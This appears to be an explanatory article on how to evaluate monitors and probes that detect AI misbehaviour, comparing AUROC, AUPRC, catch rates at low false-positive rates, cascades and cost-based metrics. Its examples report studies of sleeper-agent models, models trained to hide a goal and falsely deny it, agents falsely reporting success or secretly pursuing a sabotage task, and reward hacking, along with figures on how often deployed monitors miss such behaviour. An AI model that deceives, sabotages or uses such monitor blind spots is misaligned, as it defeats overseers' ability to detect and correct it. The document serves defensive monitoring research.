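At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with an FPR of 1% or more has a precision of at most 9.1%, even if it catches every harmful item. So 99% of the horizontal axis of the ROC plot covers thresholds at which more than 90% of alarms are false. AUROC is therefore mostly an average over thresholds that a developer would never choose, unless the detector is used as a first filter.

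Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC but differ greatly in usefulness. Probe D gives half of the harmful items higher scores than any harmless item, and cannot tell the other half from harmless ones. Its ROC curve starts at a TPR of 0.5 and rises in a straight line to (1, 1). Probe E gives half of the harmless items lower scores than any harmful item, and cannot tell the other half from harmful ones. Its curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then stays flat. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.75.

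| | Probe D | Probe E |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Highest Youden's J at any threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Precision at that threshold, π = 0.1% | 33% | 0.2% |
| TPR at an FPR of 50% | 75% | 100% |
| AUPRC, π = 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC, π = 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.002 |

In a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, each probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. Probe D would catch 500 harmful actions and Probe E would catch two. Probe E could still clear half of the harmless actions without missing any harmful ones, which would halve the number of actions a more expensive monitor has to check, but it would not help anyone who has to act on the alarms.

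A real probe has produced figures like Probe E's. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. The model behaves normally with free-tier customers. When an enterprise customer asked about the goal, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%, and caught 94% of the false ones at an FPR of 2%. With free-tier customers, the probe did no better than random flagging at the same FPR, flagging 2% of the denials of the trained goal, even though its AUROC of 75% suggests a moderately useful probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier customers, in which case the probe was right not to flag these denials.

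A high AUROC limits such differences, but they can still be large. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. The main results had AUROCs of about 99%. A reader then asked for catch rates at low false-positive rates (FPRs), which were 25.6% at an FPR of 0.1%, 89.5% at 1% and 96.8% at 5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 20%, 8% and 2% respectively. The probe was clearly good, but readers could not have told from the AUROC alone that it would miss about three quarters of the bad behaviour at an FPR of 0.1%.

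Those models are old, and the training that made them misbehave may also have made them unusually easy to detect. More recent work has found larger gaps. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with quotas, broken files or conflicting orders. Some agents reported success when they had failed. The researchers replayed runs by Gemini through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations to recognise the false reports.

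| Probe | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The AUROC of 0.979 is close to the sleeper-agent result, but the catch rate at an FPR of 1% is 18.9%, compared with 89.5% for the sleeper agents. The 18.9% is a rough estimate because it comes from seven of only 37 deceptive runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 34%. The catch rates count whole runs, while the false-positive rates count single turns, and a run lasts 16 turns on average, so more than 1% of the honest runs may contain a false alarm. That share can't exceed about 2.6%, because the AUROC would then have to be below 0.979 at a threshold that catches 18.9% of the deceptive runs.

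The choice of metric can also change how detectors compare with each other. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task alongside the one the user had given them. On one set of scenarios, their strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, and the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions had 97.7%. A developer might treat these as equal and choose on cost. But at an FPR of 1%, with the largest Qwen model as the agent, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The two comparisons may not involve exactly the same pair of detectors, and the researchers set each threshold on the same steps they scored. Still, a gap of that size matters to someone running a monitor, and a one-point difference in AUROC barely reflects it.

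Catch rates at a low FPR have their own weakness, because they depend on the threshold being set correctly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated a 2025 test of a deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at an FPR of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the catch rate was 73.2%. AUROC uses no threshold, so this kind of mistake cannot affect it. This is a good reason to report AUROC alongside the catch rate, but not instead of it.

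### The dispute over AUPRC

AUPRC seems to solve the problem of Probes D and E. At a base rate of 0.1%, it distinguishes them clearly, with a value of 0.50 for Probe D and 0.002 for Probe E. The usual advice is to prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare, and examples like this make it plausible.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong. With the help of a language model, they searched more than 1.5 million papers for its origin. They found that authors often give the advice without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it. Their main objection is mathematical, and it begins by writing both scores in the same form. Take each harmful item in turn and set the threshold t at its score. Let q(t) be the share of all items that score above t. Then

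AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − average of (1 − π) × FPR(t) / q(t)

where both averages run over the harmful items. The expression (1 − π) × FPR(t) / q(t) is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. For a given test set π is fixed, so the two scores differ only in the division by q(t). That division gives false positives more weight at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few items.

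Their second theorem considers a change to a detector that swaps a harmful item with the harmless item ranked immediately above it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top. If the two items rank first and second, precision at the harmful item rises from 50% to 100%. If the harmful item is the tenth that the detector finds and moves from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000, precision there rises from 0.999% to 1%.

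The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend weighting all mistakes equally when researchers compare methods with no particular use in mind. If misses are much worse than false alarms, they recommend a metric that gives more weight to harmful items with low scores, however rare harmful items are. AUPRC instead gives more weight to mistakes among high-scoring items, which they accept if false alarms are worse and fairness between groups is not a concern.

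The argument refutes the general rule that rare positives call for AUPRC, but there is still a case for AUPRC when a small team reads only the most suspicious items. The team will never reach the lower part of the ranking, so improvements there don't help it, even if missing a positive would do serious harm.

The base rate also determines how strongly AUPRC weights the top of the ranking. At a base rate of 50%, Probe E's AUPRC of 0.67 is not far below Probe D's 0.82. At 0.1%, precision is close to zero once the false-positive rate passes a few percent, so thresholds beyond that point add almost nothing to the area. AUPRC computed on a balanced test set therefore still gives substantial weight to thresholds with high false-positive rates, which it was supposed to avoid. To match the weighting that applies in use, researchers have to recalculate precision at every threshold for the expected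 base rate. The result then depends on very small false-positive rates, and a test with 295 honest runs, like that of *AgentDecept*, cannot measure any rate between zero and 0.3%.

McDermott and colleagues also object to using AUPRC when a population contains groups with different base rates. They prove that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities for one group, and harmful items in that group become rare enough, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUPRC, the detector improved much more for the 5% group. In the more realistic version, which shuffled many scores at once, it became worse for the 1% group. When they chose changes by AUROC, it improved for both groups together.

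The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets common in fairness research, with groups defined by sex or race. A high AUPRC was associated with a larger advantage for the group with the higher base rate when the groups' base rates differed considerably, but the results were mixed when the rates were similar.

If the same effect holds for AI monitors, a developer who tunes one on AUPRC may improve it for work where misuse is common and neglect work where misuse is rare. That could be a sensible use of limited attention if all harmful actions are equally serious, but it would be a mistake if the rare ones were the worst. For example, an agent might seldom touch its own safeguards but be able to do great damage when it does.

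Broader guides also base the choice of metric on its intended use. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure that a large international group developed for choosing metrics in medical image analysis. A researcher first describes the problem in a structured list of properties, and class imbalance is one of many.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases the choice of metric on whether the number of items to flag is fixed in advance and whether the threshold is known. It assigns AUROC and AUPRC to cases where the number is fixed but the threshold is uncertain. When each decision is independent and the threshold is uncertain, it recommends scoring the predicted probabilities directly, for example with the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities). A team that knows how many alarms it can read doesn't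 need AUROC or AUPRC, because it can compare detectors at that number of alarms.

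## Fixing a low false-positive rate and comparing catch rates

If a team can read only 500 alarms a day, any detector it uses can raise only about 500. That limit largely determines the false-positive rate, so the team can set every detector to the same rate and pick the one that catches the most. The number of alarms from N items is

alarms = N × (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With a review budget of B alarms, this gives

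FPR = (B / N − π × TPR) / (1 − π)

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful (a base rate of 0.01%), and the team can review 500. A detector that raises 500 alarms has an FPR of 0.04% if it catches every harmful action and 0.05% if it catches none. Because this range is so narrow, the team can compare detectors by how many of the 100 harmful actions each catches within it. At their present thresholds, Monitor A would raise about 100,000 alarms a day and Monitor B about 1,060, so the team would have to change both thresholds to raise fewer alarms before comparing them.

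A large part of the method's appeal is that the team doesn't need to know the base rate precisely. If only ten actions a day were harmful, the permitted FPR would be between 0.049% and 0.05%, depending on how many of them the detector caught. The approximation FPR ≈ B / N becomes inaccurate only when harmful actions would fill much of the review budget. With 1,000 harmful actions a day, as in the earlier examples, 500 reviews could not cover them all even with no false alarms. The permitted FPR would then be 0.04% for a detector that catches 10% of harmful actions and 0.01% for one that catches 40%.

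The team can also stay within its budget without labels by running a detector on a day's traffic and setting the threshold just below the 500th-highest score. It needs labelled harmful actions only to measure the catch rate.

If nobody reads the alarms, the limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) is how many interruptions users will tolerate. When Claude Code's monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. But Anthropic says the agent has to stop and ask the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the fast filter's FPR of 8.5%, an agent issuing only harmless commands would reach 20 blocks after about 235 commands on average, compared with about 5,000 at the full system's 0.4%.

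### Default thresholds

Fixing the FPR also keeps arbitrary default thresholds from affecting the comparison. Detectors usually come with a default threshold, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two judges at their defaults means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge 5,021 transcripts for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. Each judge gave a probability from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 counted as an alarm.

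| Judge | AUROC | FPR at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% |

The first three have almost the same AUROC, but at the default threshold Grok raises false alarms more than four times as often as Gemini. Grok judged only 4,602 of the transcripts, so its figures are not strictly comparable. Much of the difference may come from how the models use the scale, and a developer could remove that part by moving the thresholds. GPT-5 Nano's scores are shifted upwards, so a higher threshold would also cut its false alarms, but its AUROC suggests that it would lose many catches.

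There is also a theoretical reason to compare detectors at a fixed FPR. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest possible TPR at a given FPR comes from flagging the items with the largest likelihood ratio,

P(item | harmful) / P(item | harmless)

The base rate does not appear in this ratio. An ideal detector would rank items by it and have the highest TPR at every FPR, whether harm was common or rare. Real detectors only approximate the ratio, so one may do better at an FPR of 1% and another at 0.1%.

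### The convention in privacy research

Reporting the catch rate at a very low false-positive rate became a convention in research on membership inference, which tests whether someone can tell that a particular example was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020) complained in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that earlier studies left out the false-positive rate. Most examples were not in the training data, so an attack with many false positives is impractical even if its reported accuracy is high.

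*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. It argues against balanced accuracy partly because that metric treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although for someone extracting training data, trusting a wrong guess is much worse than missing an example. Balanced accuracy also averages over everyone. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as a practically useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about each person.

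They then tested a simple existing attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. On an image classifier, the attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples. It was good at recognising examples that had *not* been in the training data, which is far less useful to an attacker.

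Carlini and colleagues objected to AUROC because more than half of the area under this attack's curve came from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate. They preferred TPR and FPR to precision and recall because the share of members in the population is often unknown. AI developers, similarly, often don't know what share of actions are harmful.

The argument about averages applies less well to monitors. A privacy attack succeeds if it reliably exposes a few people, but a monitor has failed if it reliably catches 0.1% of harmful actions and cannot distinguish the rest from harmless ones. The case for using a low FPR to compare monitors has to rest on the limited capacity to review alarms, and a monitor's catch rate at that FPR has to be reasonably high as well as better than a rival's.

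Carlini and Terzis also worked on a misuse detector at Anthropic, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At an FPR of 1%, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These catch rates measure agreement with another detector, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. An FPR of 1% is a thousand times the strictest rate that Carlini and colleagues suggested, and would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. But Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review, so reviewers could start with the highest-priority ones.

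### How Anthropic set its deployed classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on data that Anthropic generates from a set of written rules, the "constitution". An early version, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

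For an improved version aimed at chemical weapons, they tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. They kept the combination with the highest TPR that met three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than without the classifiers, on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
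- at most 5 percentage points more than without the classifiers, on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals

This is the simplest form of this section's method, which sets the limits first and then maximises the catch rate within them. The resulting system raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Treated as a simple proportion, that increase has a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.24% to 0.59%. A system built the same way from a different set of rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% there, so the rate depends heavily on what the rules forbid.

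A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They compared four systems on production traffic:

| System | Share of production queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads each answer with its request | 0.038% | 150% |
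| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The 0.05% comes from the last system's month of scoring real traffic in a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the first published system's 0.38%. The drop is real, but little of it seems to come from the new design, since the older two-classifier design in the first row of the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073% at the newer threshold. The two publications also used different rules and measured refusals differently.

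A refusal rate counts correct refusals as well as false positives, so it is not an FPR. By the budget formula, it equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so a rate of 0.05% means that the FPR is at most about 0.05%. It doesn't show how many of the refusals were justified. In a million queries, 0.05% is 500 refusals, the same number as in the review example, so the team in that example could just about check each one if people had to.

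Two detectors calibrated to the same FPR on one kind of traffic can have different FPRs on another. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two language-model classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe caught more harmful exchanges than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. A service used mainly by chemists might therefore prefer the larger classifier, even if the probe cost nothing to run.

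### Cascades and the base rate

A cascade lets a developer reach a low final FPR without requiring one from the first detector. The cheap first stage examines everything and passes on a share q of the items, and a more expensive second stage decides about those. If the first stage passes on a share TPR₁ of the harmful items, the second stage sees a base rate of

π₂ = π × TPR₁ / q

Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their two-stage system so that the vast majority of harmful examples in their internal data would reach the second stage. About 10% of traffic was passed on. With TPR₁ close to 1 and q at 10%, the base rate rises nearly tenfold. For example, if 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful and the first stage passes on 98% of them, the second stage receives 980 harmful exchanges among 100,000, so the base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.98%.

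Suppose the second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 882 true alarms and about 990 false ones, so its precision is 47%. If it ran on the full stream with the same error rates, its precision would be 8%. The cascade's FPR, measured against all harmless exchanges, is 0.1%, far lower than either stage's FPR on its own.

This example is somewhat optimistic, because the harmless items that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary traffic will probably flag more of these. The gain is greatest when the two stages make different mistakes. On one set of exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. In their final system, the probe passes on only 5.5% of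 traffic, which could raise the base rate at the second stage up to 18-fold. The final score is a weighted combination of both detectors' scores.

The same calculation applies to Claude Code's deployed monitor. Its fast filter sends 93.4% of dangerous commands and 8.5% of ordinary ones to a slower check, multiplying the odds of danger by 11. The slower check then flags about 89% of the dangerous commands it receives and 4.7% of the ordinary ones, multiplying the odds by another 19. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision rises to about 1.1% after the filter and 17% after the check.

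Catch rates also multiply, so if later stages can only clear cases that the first stage flagged, the cascade can't catch more than the first stage does. On 1,000 synthetic cases in which an agent tries to send sensitive data out, Anthropic found that the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%. The first stage therefore needs a high TPR, and the strict limit on false positives should apply at the end of the cascade.

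The first stage also needs to use little compute. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it had to run on every exchange, so it accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe cut the first stage's compute to almost nothing.

### How many harmless examples a low rate requires

A test with 1,000 harmless examples is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1% reliably, as Monitor B's wide range showed. A detector whose true FPR is 0.1% would raise no false alarms in 37% of such tests. The next table assumes that the observed rate is exactly 0.1% and gives the 95% Wilson interval.

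| Harmless examples | False alarms | Range for the true FPR | False alarms in a million harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% | 180 to 5,600 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 540 to 1,840 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 820 to 1,220 |

After a test on 1,000 examples, a team that can review 500 alerts a day would not know whether it could read all the false alarms or fewer than a tenth of them. After a test on 10,000, it would know that there are probably more than it could read. The relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 96 false alarms, which at this rate means testing about 96,000 harmless examples.

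This uncertainty also affects the catch rate, because the developer uses the same harmless examples to choose the threshold. To flag exactly one of 1,000 harmless examples, the threshold has to lie between the highest and second-highest harmless scores, and another sample of 1,000 might give a quite different threshold. If many harmful examples score between the two thresholds, the measured catch rate will change considerably. A confidence interval for the catch rate that allows only for the number of harmful examples will therefore be too narrow.

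At 0.001%, the strictest rate Carlini and colleagues suggested, the requirement is a hundred times greater. The model in their running example had 25,000 non-members, so a single false alarm meant an FPR of 0.004%. Researchers would have to pool results from several such models to measure a lower rate.

When harm is rare, developers with live traffic can use the share of items flagged in production as an upper limit on the FPR, because almost all of the traffic is harmless. This limit needs no labels and is based on a very large sample. Many academic benchmarks, by contrast, have only a few hundred harmless examples, so an FPR of 1% is about as low as their data can support.

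### Tied scores

A developer can set a detector to a chosen FPR only if its scores are fine-grained enough. Probes output continuous numbers, but language models tend to give a few round scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that language models' ratings of answers cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. Quan and colleagues allowed scores from 0 to 100, but the stronger judges still put most transcripts near 0 or 100. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it had a model re-grade flagged Claude Code sessions for severity of harm.

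Here is an invented monitor with such a scale, tested on 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful actions:

| Score | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | FPR if this score or higher is an alarm | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 55 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 9 | 90 | 20 | 1.5% | 75% |
| 8 | 250 | 10 | 4% | 85% |
| 5 | 600 | 8 | 10% | 93% |
| 0 | 9,000 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The strictest useful threshold gives an FPR of 0.6%, so the developer cannot set this monitor to an FPR of 0.1%. An FPR of exactly 1% isn't possible either, because it falls between the FPRs at thresholds of 10 and 9.

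Software that draws the ROC curve with straight lines between its points will still report a TPR of about 64% at an FPR of 1%. To achieve that in practice, the developer would have to flag every action that scored 10 and a random 44% of those that scored 9. At an FPR of 0.1%, the monitor would flag a random one in six of the actions that scored 10 and catch about 9% of the harmful ones. Random selection makes the comparison with other detectors fair, but few teams would want to ignore five in six of their most suspicious cases at random.

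Ties can be much worse than this. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes a privacy attack that gave its most suspicious score to about 3,500 non-members, so the lowest FPR it could reach was about 33%.

A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can often use them to break the ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that reporting only the most probable score discards information contained in the full distribution. For instance, a judge that gives 60% probability to a score of 10 and 40% to a score of 9 reports 10, as does one that gives 90% and 10%. The probability-weighted averages are 9.6 and 9.9, so the second case ranks higher. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends asking every judge for a graded score and applying the threshold to that score. It recommends reporting any judge that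 doesn't produce usable grades as a single point. A comparison at a fixed FPR has to exclude such a judge unless the other detectors can be set to its FPR.

### When the order changes between 1% and 0.1%

Even with plenty of data and fine scores, the result may depend on the FPR that the developer chose. Take two more invented monitors:

| | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
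| Monitor G | 20% | 90% |
| Monitor H | 40% | 60% |

If the ROC curves are straight between these points, they cross at an FPR of about 0.46%. In a day's stream of a million actions, 100 of them harmful, a team that can read 1,000 alarms would find about 40 harmful actions with H and 20 with G. A team that can read 10,000 would find about 60 with H and 90 with G. H and G would find the same number at about 4,650 alarms, where the curves cross.

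The base rate also matters if a team needs, say, at least a quarter of its alarms to be real. At a base rate of 0.1%, Monitor H meets this requirement at an FPR of 0.1%, with a precision of 29%, but G's precision is only 17% at the same FPR and 8% at an FPR of 1%. At a base rate of 1%, G has a precision of 48% at an FPR of 1% and catches 90% of the harmful actions, so it becomes the better choice. A researcher who reports "TPR at 1% FPR" has therefore made an implicit judgement about capacity and base rate.

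Such crossings happen in practice. Carlini and colleagues found that one earlier privacy attack had an accuracy of 59.5% but failed completely at low FPRs, while another, with an accuracy of 53.5%, did better at those rates. A catch rate can also fall steeply between the two conventional settings, as it did for the sleeper-agent probes.

One response is to average the catch rate over a range of FPRs, which suits researchers who know only roughly how many alarms people can handle. The partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a limit α, and dividing it by α gives the average TPR in that range. A detector that flags at random averages α / 2, or 0.5% for a limit of 1%. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in FPR, so with a limit of 1%, nine tenths of the weight falls on FPRs above 0.1%. If we join the known points on each ROC curve with straight lines,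 Monitor G has an average TPR of about 50% up to the 1% limit and Monitor H 47%, although H catches twice as much at 0.1%. With a limit of 0.1%, H averages 20% and G 10%.

Plotting the ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis avoids the need to choose a single FPR limit. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs below 0.1% share the leftmost tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, they take up four centimetres, so readers can see where two curves cross and find the catch rate at the FPR they can accept. But this enlarges the part of the curve estimated from the fewest false alarms, and with 1,000 harmless examples there is nothing to plot between zero and 0.1%. Without error bars, the plot can easily make two detectors look different when they perform equally well.

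Capacity doesn't always decide the FPR. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate legitimate biologists, whose requests went to a less capable model. It accepted these false positives because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work.

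## Weighing misses against false alarms by cost

Anthropic's decision to accept so many false alarms on Fable 5 implies that it considers a missed case of misuse much worse than a false alarm. Every developer who picks a detector or a threshold makes a similar judgement, usually without putting a number on it. The argument for scoring detectors by cost is that developers have to state this number, so colleagues can dispute it. That is much harder when the number is implicit in a formula like F1.

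### Expected cost

Let c(miss) be the cost of missing a harmful item and c(alarm) the cost of a false alarm. Multiplying each cost by the share of items it applies to gives

expected cost per item = π × c(miss) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c(alarm) × FPR

The two costs affect how detectors rank only through their ratio r, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. In a million actions with a base rate of 0.1%, Monitor A catches 300 more harmful actions than Monitor B and raises 98,901 more false alarms, or about 330 for each extra catch. Monitor A is therefore better only if r is more than about 330.

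On the ROC plot, detectors with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

(1 − π) × c(alarm) / (π × c(miss))

Provost and Fawcett give an example in which negatives outnumber positives by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, so a detector has to gain five points of TPR to justify one more point of FPR. If a miss costs as much as 25 false alarms, as it might in fraud detection, the slope is 1/5 and a fifth of a point is enough.

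### The price in each score

The same formula gives the weight a score places on a miss relative to a false alarm. Accuracy counts the two equally, so its weight is 1. J ranks detectors by lines with a slope of 1, which corresponds to a weight of (1 − π) / π, or 999 at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Score | Price of a miss, in false alarms | Near Monitor A, π = 0.1% | Near Monitor B, π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
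| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Youden's J, balanced accuracy | (1 − π) / π | 999 | 999 |
| G-mean | (1 − π) / π × specificity / TPR | 999 | 1,663 |
| F1 | 2 / F1 − 1 | 112 | 3.3 |
| Precision | false alarms per catch | 111 | 1.7 |

The last three scores don't trade false alarms for catches at a fixed rate, so the table gives the rate for each score if the developer changed the detector slightly. Under F1, one more catch offsets 112 more false alarms from Monitor A, but only about three from Monitor B. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes a related oddity. If two systems have the same expected cost under the error costs built into F1, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1, whether or not the flags are right.

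The number of false alarms that Youden's J counts as equal to one miss depends on the base rate, although J itself does not. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that Youden meant the index to treat both errors as equally undesirable, which it does only at a prevalence of 50%. At 25%, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms. Smits doubts that an oncologist would weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men. The same objection applies to agents. If the base rate of harmful actions fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, J would count one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms instead of 999, although each missed action would do as much damage as before.

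Smits accepts J for screening for a rare disease when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. A monitor that passes its alarms to a better monitor is similar. The objection also doesn't affect Collot and colleagues' use of J to choose judges for comparing violation rates, because nobody acts on the individual verdicts.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over many assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* explains Hand's result that, if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, their distribution determines how much weight each assumption gets. The average can therefore weight these assumptions differently for two detectors on the same test, and no developer has chosen either weighting.

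Expected cost is already the standard metric in speaker recognition, and Ferrer notes that the US standards agency NIST uses it in its regular evaluations. Work on AI monitors often acknowledges that misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, but doesn't put a number on the difference. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that carry out authorised hacking, describes a miss as the harm the monitor exists to prevent and a false alarm as an unnecessary referral to a person. But it reports precision, recall and F1, and recommends one setting for developers on a budget and another for those who put recall first. Readers have to work out how bad a miss must be to justify the second setting.

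### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers compare tests over a range of prices, so doctors don't have to agree on one. They use net benefit, which converts false alarms into catches at a stated price and subtracts them:

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR / r

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who spends euros and earns dollars, and so needs an exchange rate to calculate it. For any given exchange rate between misses and false alarms, net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost. The next table gives net benefit per million actions at a base rate of 0.1%. A value of 600 is as good as catching 600 harmful actions with no false alarms.

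| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9,090 | **500** | −98,900 | 0 |
| 100 | −99 | **590** | −8,990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | **800** | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 890 | 600 | **900** | 0 |

Monitor B is the best choice if one miss is as bad as about 1.7 to 330 false alarms, and Monitor A is the best choice from 330 to about 9,000. Below 1.7, the developer would do better with no monitor, and above 9,000, it would do better to flag every action. Accuracy treats a miss as exactly as bad as one false alarm, which is below 1.7, so a monitor that never flags anything is more accurate than A or B.

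A decision curve plots net benefit against the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one harmful case, r, which doctors express as a threshold probability. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold by comparing the expected gain from treating a sick person with the expected loss from treating a healthy one. The threshold equals 1 / (1 + r). A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so r is 9 and the threshold is 10%. A developer who would accept 330 false alarms to catch one harmful action should flag any action with more than a 0.3% chance of being harmful.

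Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented study of prostate biopsies. A statistical model has a higher net benefit than a simpler test or a biopsy for everyone at all thresholds above 2% or 3%. They consider thresholds that low hard to justify for an invasive procedure, and any above 20% unreasonable. The model is therefore the best choice at nearly every plausible threshold, so there is no need to agree on an exact one.

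The people who make the decisions can supply the plausible range of thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% (accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated) to 40% (accepting 1.5). Across this range, the model had a higher net benefit than giving the extensive operation to everyone or to nobody. But the margin was small at the usual threshold of 10%, where the model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43, calculated from the published counts, for giving everyone the extensive operation.

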